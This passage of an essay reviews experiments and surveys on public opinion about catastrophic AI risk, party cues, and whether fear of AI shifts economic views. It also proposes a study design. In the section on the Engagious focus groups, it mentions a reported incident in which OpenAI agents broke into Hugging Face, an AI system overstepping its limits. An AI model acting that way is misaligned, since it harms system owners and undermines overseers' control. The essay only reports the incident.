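Researchers have tested warnings about AI more thoroughly than remedies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests a common claim among critics of AI companies, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States.

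Hoes and Gilardi gave each person in the treatment groups five headlines with short introductory texts to read. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate dangers and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT was used to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in tone.

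The experimenters then asked how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows the effects of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. The adjusted *p* is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

| Belief | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
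|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
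| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual significance threshold of 1 in 20, chance alone would make three or four of them look true even if all were false.

The headlines increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point version of the question, the effect was not significant after the correction. The best evidence for distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which was arguably close to significant. But the drop did not reappear in the larger third study. The figures for that study imply a 95 percent interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so any distraction there was very small.

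People in the third study thought AI was less capable of causing existential harms than immediate ones, and less likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they took the existential harms literally. Perhaps they were expressing a general feeling about AI rather than imagining each outcome.

The experiments test a narrower claim than the one the critics made. A person can rate two dangers highly at once, but a regulator has to divide its inspectors between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, counts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Hoes and Gilardi report average effects, so their article doesn't show whether people on the left and right reacted differently.

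### Longer articles and concrete harms

Longer texts seem to change opinion more. In an American experiment in May 2024, 829 people read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, 877 read a similar article on its dangers, and a control group of 1,330 read only a definition of AI. All then rated, from 1 to 7, how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The favorable article raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the unfavorable one lowered it by 0.80.

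These figures may be too high or too low, because the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so people who rushed stayed in it. The comparison between the two article groups is more reliable because the rule applied to both, and they differed by 1.20 points.

The unfavorable article had a much smaller effect on support for federal regulation, raising it by 0.21 points on another seven-point scale. The favorable article had no detectable effect on that support. This is experimental evidence that fear of AI and demand for regulation can change separately, as they seemed to in the German survey. However, each article covered many subjects, so the experiment can't show which argument caused the effects, and neither article was mainly about losing control of AI.

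In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Several of the researchers work for organizations that try to influence opinion or policy, which gives them practical experience but also a stake in the results. People can believe a message without being roused by it, so this advice doesn't directly address what causes belief in catastrophic AI risk.

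### Party cues and messengers

The changes in American opinion since 2021 fit party cues better than economic beliefs, but a trend can't prove that cues caused the changes. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) has the same limitation. In a survey of Germans and Americans, supporters of the Green Party and the Democratic Party were the most likely to favor all four kinds of AI moderation, including measures for safety and against bias. These views match what the parties' leaders say, which the study interprets as a sign that leaders shape their supporters' attitudes. But people who already want moderation may instead be drawn to those parties.

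A proper test would randomly attribute the same statement to different people. No published experiment seems to have done this for catastrophic AI risk. The Pro-Human Assembly made such an experiment easy to design, because Sanders and Bannon both called for restrictions on AI. An experimenter could truthfully tell some people that Sanders wants restrictions, others that Bannon does, and the rest only that some politicians do. If party cues matter, Republicans should become more worried when they hear Bannon's name and less when they hear Sanders's. If resentment of billionaires matters more, the name should make little difference.

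*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the market research firm Engagious, provides some weaker evidence about messengers. It summarizes focus groups held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a message to show how they feel about each part. The first script said that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

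For the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to the groups.

Resentment of wealth doesn't explain the difference in the first round very well. Democrats distrusted AI companies more than Republicans did in Pew's 2026 poll, so one might have expected liberals to dismiss a warning from three rich executives. Perhaps liberals already found the conclusion plausible, or believed the warnings because they went against the executives' own interests. Conservatives may have suspected the executives of wanting regulation for their own benefit, as Sacks does.

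The firm's summary doesn't name the client or give the number of participants. The firm praises messages for building support for "safety guardrails", which suggests that the client wanted such rules, though an industry group might also pay to learn how its opponents could win. Engagious also didn't assign the two scripts at random. Participants heard them in different sessions, weeks apart, and the firm had changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The Hugging Face story may have been what persuaded people, but the comparison can't establish that.

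The focus groups suggest that solution aversion may depend on how the remedy is described. In the first round, people supported six specific policies, such as requiring companies to report incidents, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they mistrusted bureaucracy. An experiment that described the remedy only as regulation might therefore produce more aversion than one that described an emergency off switch for an AI system.

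### Whether fear of AI changes economic views

Causation could also run the other way, with worry about AI making people more hostile to markets, as the Hot Air post assumes. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiment, conducted in the United States, Germany and Italy just before the American election of November 2024.

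Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned 11,418 people to read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The third said the future was uncertain and promised some promotion of AI and some protection for workers. People had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they couldn't simply skip it.

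Among people shown no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 percentage points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their answers.

The effect on economic preferences was much less clear. People could choose any number of nine policies, including a universal income, higher minimum wages, breaking up big technology companies and subsidies for innovation. All three statements slightly raised support for redistribution, by similar amounts. If fear about jobs were turning people against markets, the optimistic statement shouldn't have had that effect. Perhaps reading anything about AI and the economy made people more inclined to choose policies. The forecasts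 did affect support for one narrower policy, a tax on robots, which was more popular after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of language models doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for traditional redistribution. In both experiments, people wanted action on the technology but did not become more left-wing in general.

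The effects of the statements did not differ significantly by political ideology. This is mildly surprising if solution aversion is strong, because the pessimistic politician's promise to protect workers should have made people on the right resist the forecast. But the experiment mainly measured what people wanted politicians to do, not how bad they thought the problem was. Each statement also combined a forecast with a remedy, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

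The pessimistic statement did not significantly change people's willingness to sign any of three petitions on Change.org, while the optimistic and balanced statements each lowered it by about 3 percentage points. Stated willingness was a poor guide to behavior, since almost 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition and only about 3 percent did.

The effects on policy preferences didn't last. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences between the groups. One speech is unlikely to move people toward socialism for long, though years of alarming news could have an effect that no short experiment would detect.

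### A fake forecast of winners and losers

A smaller study, Dollman's *AI Dislocation and Economic Ideology* (2025), looked directly at economic ideology. Americans read that AI would reshape the distribution of income and then answered four questions about themselves. They believed that an algorithm would use their answers to predict how AI would affect them, but the prediction was random. Half were told that people like them would gain income and prestige relative to others, and the other half that they would lose both.

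The 178 people in the analysis then answered questions about capitalist values, socialist and free-market views of the world, and hostility to people at the top of society. To test whether they would rather hurt the rich or help the poor, one question offered a choice between an extra 50 percent tax on the richest 1 percent, which would raise $100 million for the poor, and an extra 10 percent tax, which would raise $200 million.

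None of these measures differed significantly between the two groups. The forecast did appear to affect opinions of AI, since people who received good news were almost twice as likely to call AI important and a force for good. Personal prospects may therefore affect how people feel about AI without changing their economic ideology, although Dollman treats the difference in opinions only as a check that people had taken in the forecast.

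Dollman acknowledges the study's weaknesses. Some participants were retired, so AI could not ruin their careers, and some guessed that the forecast was fake. The participants were also an unusual group, left over from another experiment because they had declined to side with either Israel or the Palestinians. The sample was also small. With about 89 people in each group, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.42 standard deviations, which would be large for a few sentences of text. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, it would need more than 3,000 people in total.

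Dollman hoped a forecast would change people's economic ideology, but he points out that studies of lottery winners and of people who receive a basic income have reached different conclusions about whether even real money does so. This is a serious obstacle to testing the proxy claim's fourth prediction, that worry about AI changes when economic views change. Neither Dollman nor Lord could detectably shift the views in question, so neither could test whether fears changed too.

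### An experiment on AI, wealth and theft

Since economic views are so hard to change, it would be easier to vary what people are judging, as in the comparison of two supermarket chains. Experimenters could randomly assign each participant to read one of six descriptions, in which an AI system, a firm or a person gathers $500 billion in ten years by either honest trade or theft.

The amount, the industry and the length of the text would have to be the same in every version. Before reading, participants would answer questions on redistribution and big business, and separate questions on whether markets work well. After reading, they would rate how likely the situation was to lead to serious harm and, separately, how unfair it was, since people can resent a fortune without fearing it.

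Three explanations of the worry about AI systems gathering resources predict different answers:

| Comparison | Dislike of all great wealth | Objection to ill-gotten gains | Fear of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, firm and person, all trading honestly | Equally worrying | None very worrying | AI the most worrying |
| Theft compared with trade | Little difference | Large difference for all three | Largest difference for AI |
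| Economic left compared with right | Left more worried about all three | Little difference | Little difference about AI |

Theft by an AI should matter to people who fear losing control because it shows that the system will break rules, whereas everybody already knew that some people do. The version with an honest AI is therefore the most informative, since that AI is wealthy but has not been shown to break rules.

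The experimenter could also ask participants whether anyone could stop the AI, the firm or the person if necessary. If the people who worry about the honest AI are mostly those who think nobody could stop it, that would be evidence that they fear losing control. It wouldn't be proof, because people might fear a thing first and then decide that it is unstoppable. To address this, the experimenter could add a sentence to half of the texts saying that a court can freeze all the assets within an hour. This should calm people who fear losing control and do little for people who object to the fortune.

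The experiment would need about 400 people per version, or 2,400 in all, to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two of the six versions. Testing whether that difference is a fifth of a standard deviation larger on the economic left than on the right would take four times as many people, about 9,400, before adding the sentence about the court. That would be expensive but possible, since Battiston and colleagues surveyed more people than that in less than a month.
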